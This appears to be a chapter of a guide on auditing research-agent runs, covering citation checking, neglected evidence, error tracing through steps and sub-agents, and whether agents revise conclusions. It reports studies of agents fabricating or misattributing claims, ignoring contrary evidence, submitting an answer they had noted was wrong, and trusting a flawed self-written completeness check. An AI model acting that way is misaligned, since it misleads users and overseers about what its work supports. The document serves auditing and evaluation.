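A reader who compares the cited addresses with the log of fetched pages can see immediately that the agent in the smoking run cited B's page without opening it.

Commercial models often cite documents without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports each from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both with web search. Luna explicitly requested the full page for 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 did so for 2%. In about two thirds of the reports, the agent made no such request.

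A snippet can contain everything needed to establish a simple fact. GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly when it was given snippets chosen by *CORE* and could ask for more of the surrounding text, compared with 84.7% when it used a harness that had another model summarise whole pages. But when Chen, Ma and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only the opening of each document, it answered 35.4% correctly, compared with 43.6% when it could open the rest. A snippet selected to match the query is clearly better than one cut off at a fixed length.

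An agent needs to read more of a page to support a conclusion than to support a simple fact, because the limits of a finding are often stated elsewhere in the text. Singha Roy and colleagues used a model to judge whether each conclusion was stronger than the cited documents warranted. At first, the judge rated 29% of Luna's conclusions and 61% of Sonnet 5's as materially overstated. Giving the models the full documents reduced this to 23% and 51%, and also telling them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence reduced it to 12% and 25%. The exact levels are uncertain, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags. But opening a page seems to help mainly when the agent also looks for limits on its claim.

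The snippet on B contains the 13%, so the auditor should record the figure as "supported by a snippet, page not opened" rather than as invented. The snippet would be enough if the question had asked only for B's rate in 2020. A comparison over ten years requires opening the page, because a footnote may qualify one of the figures.

The agent's choice of which results to open can also bias its answer. Suppose a search returns ten studies, five for a claim (+1) and five against it (−1), so their average is 0. An agent that opens three studies for the claim and one against it gets an average of 0.5, even though every citation in its report can be correct. Xiao and colleagues correct for this by predicting a score for every document and then adjusting the average prediction using the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to choose. Compared with averaging the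 scores of the opened documents, this reduced the error by 60.1% over 216 runs of a public agent, but by only 9.2% on questions from medical reviews.

The method needs a fixed list of candidate documents and the logged probability that the agent would choose each one, and an ordinary record includes neither. A crude version needs only the stored search results. The auditor reads some that the agent skipped and checks whether they tend to support the opposite conclusion.

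### Whether the agent used what it read

Agents retrieve more relevant documents than they use. GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% of the relevant documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* but cited 62.3%. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, therefore separately scores whether an agent found the right documents and whether it recovered the evidence in them.

In DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues try to measure how serious the neglect is. A program sorts the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the question's requirements. A group counts as used if any passage in it supported one of the agent's claims. Each ignored group gets a penalty:

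P = S × N / R

S is the number of passages in the group, N is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used, and R is the group's rank. The penalty is highest when an agent ignores a large group near the top and uses many lower-ranked ones. The table applies the penalty to an invented set of passages from the smoking run.

| Rank R | Group | Passages S | Used? | N | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
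| 1 | B had 13% in 2020 | 3 | Yes | – | – |
| 2 | B had 15% in 2020 | 1 | No | 3 | 1 × 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
| 3 | A's rates | 2 | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | C's rates | 2 | Yes | – | – |
| 5 | D's rates | 2 | Yes | – | – |
| 6 | Cigarette taxes | 4 | No | 0 | 4 × 0 / 6 = 0 |

The final score divides the total penalty by roughly the largest possible penalty, which the agent would get by ignoring the two top groups and using the other four. That penalty would be 4 × (3/1 + 1/2) = 14, so the score is 1.5 / 14 = 0.11.

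That is a low penalty for ignoring the one passage that overturns the answer, and it could even be 0. The passages with 13% and 15% both give B's smoking rate in 2020, so the program might well put them in the same group. Because the agent used the 13%, the whole group would then count as used.

The six agents that Zhan and colleagues tested scored from 0.10 to 0.48:

| Agent | Score for neglected evidence |
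|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.10 |
| Qwen | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 |
| Grok | 0.48 |

The Salesforce agent's low score is weak evidence of good research. Zhan and colleagues think it probably reflects a narrower search, which leaves less to ignore. The same agent also neglected the most requirements in its plans.

Leaving a passage unused is often the right decision. A fifth page with A's smoking rates adds nothing, and a blog post that contradicts the statistics office may not be worth mentioning. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) compared research agents with simpler systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. The agents' advantage came more from leaving out distracting material and connecting the rest to the report than from finding more relevant evidence. Even among the most relevant quarter of groups in DeepHalluBench, agents ignored 74% of the large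 ones and 84% of the small ones, and probably not all of these were mistakes.

Leaving out a passage is a fault if it would have changed the answer or made it less certain, as the 15% for B clearly would have. An auditor without time to read everything should start with passages that appear only once and those the agent found late in the run, because agents in the study tended to neglect both.

### Several pages with one origin

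Suppose four pages give 13% for B and one gives 15%. If the four report separate surveys, the 13% is well supported. If all four copied the statistics office's press release, each figure has only one source.

The lower rate of neglect for large groups suggests that agents favour evidence that keeps turning up, which makes them prone to this mistake. The DeepHalluBench penalty has the same weakness. If two more websites had copied the 15%, the penalty for ignoring it would have risen from 1.5 to 4.5 without any new evidence. Software that removes duplicates may not help either. *CORE* suppresses a repeated snippet only if it comes from the same document, so an agent still receives the same sentence twice if it appears on two websites.

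The auditor finds copies by tracing each figure back to whoever measured it. Identical sentences, the same unusual rounding or a link to the same report are good clues. The auditor then counts each origin once, however many pages repeat it. Xiao and colleagues allow for this by letting evaluators give duplicated sources less weight. The auditor should also merge copies before anyone calculates the overlap between sub-agents. Otherwise, if one sub-agent found the press release and the other found a copy, they would seem to have found different sources, and the estimate of what they missed would be too high.

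### Claims that nothing exists

The claim "There are no smoking data for E" depends entirely on whether the search would have found such data if they existed, because there is no page an auditor could open to check it.

Let r be the probability that a search would find the data if they exist, and suppose the auditor initially thinks it equally likely that they exist or don't. If the search finds nothing, the probability that they exist falls to (1 − r) / (2 − r). This is 17% for a thorough search with r = 0.8, but 44% for a poor one with r = 0.2, which is little changed from the initial 50%.

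One way to judge r is to check how the same kind of query did where the answer is known. If "adult smoking rate" plus the country's name led straight to official figures for A, B, C and D, then finding nothing for E with the same query is some evidence that E has no official figure, provided the search ran without an error. The evidence is weaker if E publishes its statistics in a language the agent never searched in.

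An agent that reports finding nothing hasn't necessarily searched carefully. On DeepHalluBench's 25 unanswerable questions, Qwen's agent correctly reported that there was no answer 72% of the time, and Gemini's never did. But Qwen's agent also solved none of the 25 answerable questions. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on both kinds. The safest report states only what the agent established, for example "Three searches in English on 4 October found no official figure for E".

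### What systematic reviewers report

Systematic reviewers faced the same problem long before research agents existed, since few readers will repeat a search that took months. They responded by agreeing on what a review must disclose. Under the PRISMA-S checklist of 2021, reviewers should name every database, copy each search exactly as run, and give the dates, any limits such as language, and the number of records from each source. Under the broader PRISMA 2020 rules, they should also list studies that seemed to qualify but were left out, and give the reasons.

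Without rerunning the search, a reader who knows the subject can spot a missing synonym in a printed query or notice that the reviewers searched only in English. A research agent usually gives the reader a list of cited sources, which shows neither the queries nor the sources it found but didn't cite.

A report on the smoking run in this style would have listed queries for A, B, C and D and none for E. It would have recorded that the agent cited B's page from a snippet, named the source with 15%, and left the reason for excluding that source blank. A program can fill in the queries, dates, result counts and fetched pages from the record, which is safer than relying on the model's memory. The reasons for leaving out a source must come from the model, so an auditor should trust them no more than its other explanations.

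## Checking claims against sources and tracing errors back

An agent can search well, open the right pages and still write something those pages don't support. To catch this, an auditor first checks each claim in the finished report against the page it cites, then traces the faulty claims back through the record to the step where they began.

### Cutting the report into claims

Suppose the agent in the smoking run had written, "Smoking in B fell from 22% in 2010 to 13% in 2020, the largest fall of the five countries." Most of this sentence matches B's figures, so a judge giving one verdict on the whole sentence might accept it. Splitting it into atomic claims separates the 2010 rate, the 2020 rate and the comparison with the other four countries. Only the comparison, which is the part the user asked for, lacks support.

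*Thomson* (2026) describes a typical procedure for evaluating research reports. The procedure splits the text into sentences, extracts the claims, clarifies ambiguous wording, divides compound claims and then verifies each one. Ambiguous wording has to be clarified first because nobody can check "It fell to 13%" without knowing what "it" refers to.

Next, the auditor has to work out which citation belongs to which claim. *Thomson* reports that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. Its procedure therefore checks each claim against the sources cited in the same paragraph, then checks any claim still without a verdict against the claims that have already passed. If a verified claim implies the new one, the new one passes too. Without this second step, a report's closing summary could look unsupported only because it repeats earlier findings without their citations.

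The auditor also needs the text of the cited page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automatically extract a report's citations and retrieve the cited pages so that a person or a model can judge each citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, instead take the text from the log of the run, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed. They use the same log to discard cited addresses that the agent never retrieved. An auditor with a good log should do the same.

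A claim has to match its source page on the number, the group, the place, the date and what the number measures. If B's page gives 13% for adults under 65, it only partly supports a claim about all adults.

An agent can overstate a source in words as easily as in numbers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined claims by six AI systems that an existing paper came close to a new research question. In a test where the systems were given the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. The sample is small, but rechecking a claim against its source apparently catches many errors, even when the same system made the claim.

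### Misattributed or fabricated

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, Zhan and colleagues call the claim *misattributed* if another document the agent retrieved supports it and *fabricated* if none does. DeepHalluBench, their benchmark for errors during a run, distinguishes these cases in two rounds.

In the first round, a program compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites, and each claim in the agent's working notes with everything the agent retrieved. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another checks each claim first, and a large language model handles the cases the small model can't settle. The program stores the supported claims.

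In the second round, the program rechecks the claims that failed. If a failed claim has a citation, the program searches all the retrieved documents for support. It labels the claim misattributed if any document supports it and fabricated if none does. If the claim comes from the agent's notes, the program checks whether it is consistent with the stored claims, because the agent may have been reasoning about its earlier findings. It labels the claim fabricated if the stored claims don't support it.

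The table applies these rules to five claims from an invented report on the smoking question. The agent never opened B's page, so the table uses the stored snippet instead.

| Claim | Page cited | Page that supports it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B had 22% in 2010 | B's | B's | Supported |
| B had 13% in 2020 | B's | B's | Supported |
| D had 25% in 2010 | B's | D's | Misattributed |
| D had 17% in 2020 | D's | D's | Supported |
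| B had the largest fall of the five | B's | None | Fabricated |

The score for these errors is the share of misattributed and fabricated claims, here (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4.

The agent inferred the last claim from incomplete figures, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for it. A claim would get the same label if the model had correctly recalled it from training, or if the record had lost the page that supported it. Zhan and colleagues' rebuilt records may lack sources that an agent read but its provider didn't show.

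On DeepHalluBench's 100 questions, the six agents had these rates:

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

The totals for the first four agents are almost equal, but OpenAI's agent fabricated claims about twice as often as it misattributed them. Someone repairing the report can fix a misattributed claim with a new citation, but has to do new research for a fabricated one or delete it.

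Agents' error rates are probably lower in everyday use, since DeepHalluBench is a stress test. The claim checker was right 95.2% of the time on FEVER, a standard set of fact-checking problems, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, which contains scientific claims. Because the checker makes that many mistakes, a difference of a point or two between agents means very little.

### The right number from the wrong place

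An auditor who only searches the record for each number in the report can miss an invented figure. In the smoking run, a search for "13%" would succeed even if the agent had invented B's figure, because C's rate in 2020 was also 13%.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that this kind of mistake is common. They labelled by hand 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that AI agents had written for *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of unsolved scientific problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that looked only for the number accepted 87–95% of these misattributed figures.

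Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the description of each stored result, and tests the match against nearby decoy numbers. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the right source. This is good precision for a program that uses no language model, but the checker certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. Annotators could also trace most of the claims it did not certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. An auditor who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore mostly reject good claims.

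A language model given the same evidence as the strict checker recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both. One way is to accept the claims that pass the strict checker, use the model to sort the rest, and have a person read the numbers that matter most to the conclusion.

### An audit of commercial agents

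Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited commercial search and research products with 303 questions, and collected the results as of 27 August 2025. For each answer, they built two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the first table, C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j. In the second, S_ij is 1 if source j supports statement i, whether or not the statement cites it. Two of their measures compare the tables:

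citation accuracy = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ S_ij

Three of the invented smoking report's five citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 3/5. Its sources support four of its claims, and it cites the right source for three of them, so its thoroughness is 3/4. The audit also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, which would be one in five here.

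| Agent | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

Some of these figures look wrong. An average Perplexity answer had 30.1 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations should have led to a supporting page. But only 22.5% of the statements, or about seven, were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, an average answer had only 0.2 relevant statements with support. The 58% and 97.5% figures can both be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5's figure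 of 87.5% also appears for two other measures that have no obvious reason to match it, and the paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.

The verdicts on support are uncertain too. On 100 of these checks, the model judge's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts. About 15% of the web addresses returned errors, so the researchers left those sources out. The products have also changed since August 2025. The broad result that commercial agents' citations often don't support the statements next to them is more believable than the ranking.

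The audit also checks each statement against one source at a time. But a claim like "Smoking fell more in B than in D" needs support from both countries' pages together. A report that combines its sources well, as the user wanted, could therefore lose marks. For such claims, the auditor has to gather all the relevant passages and check whether they support the claim together.

### Why a rubric score can miss these faults

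Graders who use a rubric often read only the report. *RubricAtlas* (2026) includes factual and citation accuracy in its rules, but its judge has no web access, so it can catch only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge. If a citation for D's smoking rate linked to B's statistics office, such a judge would have little reason to doubt it unless the web address revealed the mismatch. *ClaimProbe* (August 2026) found omissions and misattributions that rubric scores did not reflect.

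*CompareDR* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less work than checking every claim. The judge first scores the report, after being warned that the web addresses in it don't prove its claims are supported. For each criterion, the judge may then request one narrow outside check, but only if the result could change the score. This focuses the effort on useful checks if the judge doubts the right claims, but it will probably miss a false figure that looks ordinary.

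### Going back through the run

A faulty claim in the report may come from a mistake made much earlier. In the smoking run, the claim "B had the largest fall of the five" first appears at step 7, but the agent made the mistake at step 1, when it left out E.

Zhan and colleagues linked each error to later claims and actions that seemed to depend on it. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. The Salesforce agent's errors came later. For most of the agents, a wrong short answer often followed a fabricated claim in the agent's intermediate summaries. A user who reads only the answer doesn't see those summaries.

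*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a system built to find the faulty spans in a completed run. DRIFT uses language models in three main stages and gives them only the question and the text of the spans.

A model reads the whole run and builds a ledger of the claims that matter to the answer, including decisions such as "this is the right person" or "we have searched enough". For each claim, the ledger records where the agent introduced it, where it first affected the answer, which later spans used it and how firmly the agent had committed to it. For example, a name in a search query is only exploratory, but it becomes a commitment once the agent treats it as settled.

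A second stage searches the record for evidence and gives each important claim one of four support ratings. Support is *direct* if the evidence establishes the claim, and *weak* if the evidence is related but the decisive link is partial, unchecked or based on a snippet. It is *missing* if nothing in the record establishes the claim, and *conflicting* if something contradicts it.

The last stage traces the badly supported claims through the later spans. It marks a span as an error if the agent commits to such a claim there, builds on it or puts it in the answer. A weak rating alone doesn't make a span an error, because the agent may have dropped the claim before it did any harm.

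A ledger for the smoking run, with each step treated as a span, might contain these entries:

| Claim | Introduced | First affects the answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing A to D is enough | Step 1 | Step 7 | Missing |
| B had 13% in 2020 | Step 3 | Step 7 | Weak at step 3, conflicting from step 6 |
| D fell from 25% to 17% | Step 5 | Step 7 | Direct |
| B had the largest fall of the five | Step 7 | Step 7 | Missing |

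An auditor who followed DRIFT's rules would probably mark steps 1, 6 and 7. In step 1 the agent settled on four countries, and in step 6 it kept the 13% despite the second source. Step 3 is debatable, because taking a figure from a snippet is a normal way to start. If the agent had later opened the page and confirmed the 13%, there would be nothing to mark.

A judge has to tolerate failed searches and abandoned guesses because a good research run contains many of them. If the judge flags every one, the decision that made the answer wrong will be hard to find among the flags.

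### Where the errors are

To test DRIFT, Wang and colleagues first collected 2,790 runs in which three models, each in two agent frameworks, attempted 465 tasks from public question sets. Two language models proposed faulty spans in each run. Seven human experts then accepted, changed or added to the proposals, each spending more than 300 hours on the work.

The experts found at least one error in 67.7% of runs, including 97.3% of those that failed and 36.9% of those that succeeded. One successful run, for example, named the right essay on the Crimean War without adequate evidence.

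From these three percentages, we can calculate that about 49% of all runs gave the right answer, including about 96% of the runs without a marked error and about 27% of the runs with one. So in this collection, a careful reading of the process predicted whether the answer was right. But the experts could see the correct answer while they worked, which probably made them look harder for errors in the runs that had failed. The connection would likely be weaker for an auditor who doesn't know the answer.

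The experts marked errors in only 2.9% of the spans in which the agent was searching, compared with 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error, which excludes failed searches and tentative ideas, so a search span can hardly count as wrong unless the agent builds on it. A search the agent never made also has no span to mark. Still, an auditor short of time should read the decisions first and then go back to the searches behind them.

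An error's frequency is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with such a gap failed less often than runs in which the agent had skipped a check, looked among the wrong set of candidates or stuck to an early guess. Leaving E out of the comparison is an example of looking among the wrong set of candidates.

### How well DRIFT finds them

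Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the runs with errors for a test set called TELBench. Each run has about 12 spans. They kept only errors that a reader could verify from the record, which makes the test fair but excludes mistakes that only a subject expert would notice.

They measured how well a judge finds the faulty spans with *F1*, which combines precision P (the share of flagged spans that are really errors) with recall R (the share of real errors that the judge flags):

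F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A separate score, first-error accuracy, measures how often the judge identifies the earliest error. The table compares each model's performance when it simply reads the whole run with its performance inside DRIFT.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with DRIFT | First error alone | First error with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
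| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT improved every model's F1 by at least 17 points. Codex and Claude Code, coding agents that the researchers adapted for the same job, sometimes did worse than a model that simply read the run. So the gain seems to come from the ledger and the checks that follow, not merely from letting a model work longer. DRIFT used about three times as many tokens as a plain reading with DeepSeek or GPT-5.4, and nearly five times as many with Gemini.

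DRIFT was much less successful at finding where a run first went wrong. The abstract advertises gains of up to 30 percentage points in both measures, but the largest overall gain in first-error accuracy is 13.4. On the 400 hardest runs, DRIFT identified the first error only 7% to 12% of the time. Picking one of 12 spans blindly would succeed about 8% of the time. (The hard runs are longer than average, so blind picking would do a little worse on them.)

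A question about snooker shows why the first error is hard to find. An agent had to identify a match from clues that included the year the loser turned professional. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking the other clues, and later used the winner's year as if it were the loser's. The experts marked four spans, from the early choice to the final answer. Most simpler judges flagged only the mix-up of winner and loser, so they missed the first error and scored an F1 of 0.4, with perfect precision but a recall of 1/4. DRIFT found all four spans when run with Claude or DeepSeek.

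For now, an auditor can use a tool like DRIFT to choose which parts of a long run to read, but the point it identifies as the origin of an error is only a suggestion.

An agent could make this work easier by keeping the ledger during the run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record with links to its evidence. Suppose a draft says a new method gains 4.2 points, which is more than the experiment log supports. A reviewer can list the contradicted claims and follow the links from this one back to the draft where it appeared. The paper gives a worked example but no measured results. If the agent writes the ledger itself, an auditor also has to check that it listed its doubtful claims, because it probably wouldn't list assumptions like "comparing A to D is enough".

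### Blame among sub-agents

Many research systems divide the work. One sub-agent searches and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a lead agent writes the report. A figure can change at any of these handovers.

Hirsch and colleagues identify which agent caused an error by judging each agent only against the inputs it received, which they assume for this purpose are correct. A model extracts the passages in those inputs that bear on a sentence, and the sentence must then pass four tests in order.

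| Test | Fault if the sentence fails |
|---|---|
| The passages together fully support it | Hallucination |
| They still do after removing passages without a citation | Reliance on uncited input |
| The sentence has a citation of its own | Uncited output |
| The passages behind its citations fully support it | Insufficient citations |

The method traces an error back from a faulty sentence in the final report. If the sentence fails one of the four tests, the method attributes the error to the agent that wrote it. If the sentence passes, the method moves to the agents that supplied the supporting passages and tests those passages in the same way. It stops when it finds a fault or reaches an original web page.

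Suppose the lead agent writes "B had 13% in 2020" and cites the statistics office. The notes it received contain the same figure and citation, so the lead agent passes. But the search summary behind the notes gives 15%. The sentence in the notes therefore fails the first test, and the sub-agent that wrote it made the error.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table gives the results for the agents responsible for nearly all the errors in the final reports.

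| System and agent | Sampled sentences with a fault | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, lead agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q, note-writer | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent, lead agent | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent, chapter-writer | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit, lead agent | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's note-writer made mistakes more than twice as often as its lead agent, but far fewer errors were traced to it. One reason is that much of what a sub-agent writes never reaches the report. The tracing method also contributes, because it works backwards from the end of the run and stops at the first fault it finds. If the note-writer invented a figure and the lead agent then dropped the figure's citation, the error would be traced only to the lead agent. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the lead agent made the last mistake. Anyone repairing the system should also test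 the sub-agents separately.

The type of fault also differed between systems. About 70% of the faults that AI-Q's lead agent added to the final reports involved citations, while 95% of TrajectoryKit's final-report errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit's lead agent often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. It runs on a much smaller model than the other two lead agents do, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested the same system with different models.

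Agents that summarised one page at a time were the most reliable, with faults in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples. In AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together had faults in 62.0%. Based on this finding, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's lead agent snippets from single pages instead of the combined notes, and the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

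To check the method, people judged 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method's verdicts matched theirs on 76% of the sentences, and its choice of supporting sentences matched theirs 75% of the time. The second figure matters more for tracing, because each move to an earlier agent depends on having found the right passage. If each move had a 75% chance of being correct and mistakes were independent, two moves in a row would be correct 56% of the time, and three would be correct 42% of the time. An auditor can therefore trust a short trace more than a long one, and should read the passages at each handover before blaming a component.

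### What support does not settle

A claim can match its source and still be false. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) notes that FACT, which tests whether pages support the statements that cite them, does not establish that the source is reliable or the claim true. If B's statistics office published 13% by mistake, an agent that copied the figure accurately would pass the test.

Testing whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the report's own citations. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a verification agent that checks claims in several steps. On the benchmark built alongside it, the agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, and 14.3 points more accurate than a research agent adapted to the task. But checking claims this way is itself research, and someone may want to audit the record of that work too.

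A true claim can also lack support in the record. The claim that smoking in E hardly changed may come from the model's training text, and it may be correct. The auditor should then write "no support found in this run" rather than "false". That note is enough if the fact doesn't affect the answer, but a fact that decides the answer needs a source before anyone relies on it.

A report can score well on citations even when its most important claim is unsupported. Suppose the smoking report listed the 2010 and 2020 rates for A, B, C and D, each with the right citation, and then stated that B had the largest fall of the five. If the checker accepted the snippet on B, eight of the nine claims would pass, for a score of 89%. The auditor should check the ninth claim first, because it answers the question and the record contains nothing about E to support it.

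## Checking whether conclusions changed with the evidence

Every claim in a report can match its source even if the agent would have given the same answer whatever it read. To see whether the conclusion depended on the evidence, an auditor can check whether the agent revised its answer after finding something that counted against it. A counterfactual test, which changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes, would show this more directly, but it requires running the agent again.

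### Turning a record into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues label the parts of a record by their role in the reasoning, then link the parts that depend on one another.

| Label | Meaning | In the smoking run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim the agent could still revise | B has the largest fall so far |
| Test | An action that seeks information | The search for D's figures |
| Evidence | What a tool returned | D had 25% in 2010 and 17% in 2020 |
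| Judgement | An interpretation of the evidence | D fell by 8 points, less than B |
| Update | A change from one hypothesis to a revised one | None |
| Commitment | Settling on an answer without full support and not revising it | The answer is B |

In the finished graph, an update is a link between two hypotheses. Other links show, for example, which evidence a test produced or which hypothesis that evidence informs or contradicts. A program then searches the graph for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to a test, which is an untested claim, or evidence with no link to any later reasoning, which the agent gathered but never used.

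The last part of the smoking run would look like this:

Step 5: search for D → 25% and 17% → D fell by 8 points → B still leads → answer B

Step 6: second source → B had 15% in 2020 → no link

The check flags step 6 because nothing later in the run uses the 15%. It doesn't flag the missing country E because the graph only includes searches the agent made. If the agent had dismissed the second source as less authoritative, the 15% would link to that judgement and the check would not flag step 6, even if the judgement was unreasonable.

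A real record from the study contains a more obvious fault, which the graph shows as a contradiction with no update after it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum. It simulated the spectrum of one candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It wrote that the candidate was wrong, then submitted it anyway on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

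### The study of AI scientists

The study covered more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. In four, the agent had a known procedure to follow, such as running a molecular simulation. In a fifth, it had to plan how to synthesise a molecule. In the remaining three, it had to infer something hidden: a molecule's structure, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

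They labelled a sample of the records, apparently 626, and found these patterns:

| What the agent did | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and never used it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In two domains, molecular structures and ions, the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six trials. An agent that succeeds half the time would do about as badly, with a 6% chance of four successes in a row and a 3% chance of five.

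In a separate experiment, the researchers started agents partway through an earlier run. In the same two domains, starting from the first one or two steps of a successful run didn't help. Agents that inherited all but the last one or two steps of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. This suggests that agents rarely abandon a bad line of reasoning they have inherited, although in the ion task the failed run may also have used up some of the limited sample.

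### What the percentages mean

The 68% is the share of records with at least one unused result, so it depends on how many results an agent collects. If an agent failed to use each result 5% of the time, a run with 7 results would have a 30% chance of being flagged, and a run with 20 would have a 64% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, but it had unused evidence in 81% of its records, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS. A high rate is therefore not a reliable sign of a worse agent.

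Many unused results also don't matter, because the study counts every tool response as evidence, including a routine list of files. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of records from domains with a known procedure and in 60% of records from domains that required inference. The 60% is more worrying, because there may be little to revise when the procedure is known.

The 26% is a share of all records, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it isn't the share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised. Sonnet revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its records and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21% and 24%. Some records may contain both, so these figures don't give an exact revision rate, but they suggest that agents often revise when something contradicts them.

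The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. It was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and each missing link can make evidence look unused. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels and links in a sample of 25 records, but they reviewed only what the model had proposed, so this figure doesn't measure how many links it missed.

The study's appendix also gives conflicting figures for Sonnet's revisions after a refutation, with the 41% in a table but 4% in the accompanying text. The study is good evidence that these faults are common, but its exact rates are much less certain.

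### Whether newer agents do better

GPT-4o was released in 2024, so the results could be out of date. Lee and colleagues found related faults in newer agents when they read 64 runs from their benchmark of unsolved scientific problems. In 58 of them, the agent relied on a check that was too limited or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement and carried on.

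In one case, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether its experiments were complete. It based the program on a schedule that left out four planned experiments, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. The agent kept trusting this result in later reviews.

In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether it transferred. It had already tried hard to improve the method, and it then wrote the paper with these limitations instead of trying another approach. Because an agent can report bad results without changing its plan, an auditor needs to check what the agent did after each bad result as well as what it wrote.

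### Whether outcome tests can find these faults

Whether outcome tests miss these failures, as Ríos-García and colleagues claim, also depends on which outcome the test asks for.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave seven models simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault each. Each model could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effect on three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a change to cure the organism. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 cured every one but named the right fault in only 55%, so a test that graded only the cure would have missed the wrong diagnoses.

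The same approach would help with the smoking question. If the question asked for all five falls, an answer key would reveal that the figure for E is missing. It wouldn't reveal that the agent ignored the 15%, because the agent's answer of 13% matches the key. So the claim is too strong as a general rule, but even a well-chosen outcome test can't show where the reasoning went wrong.

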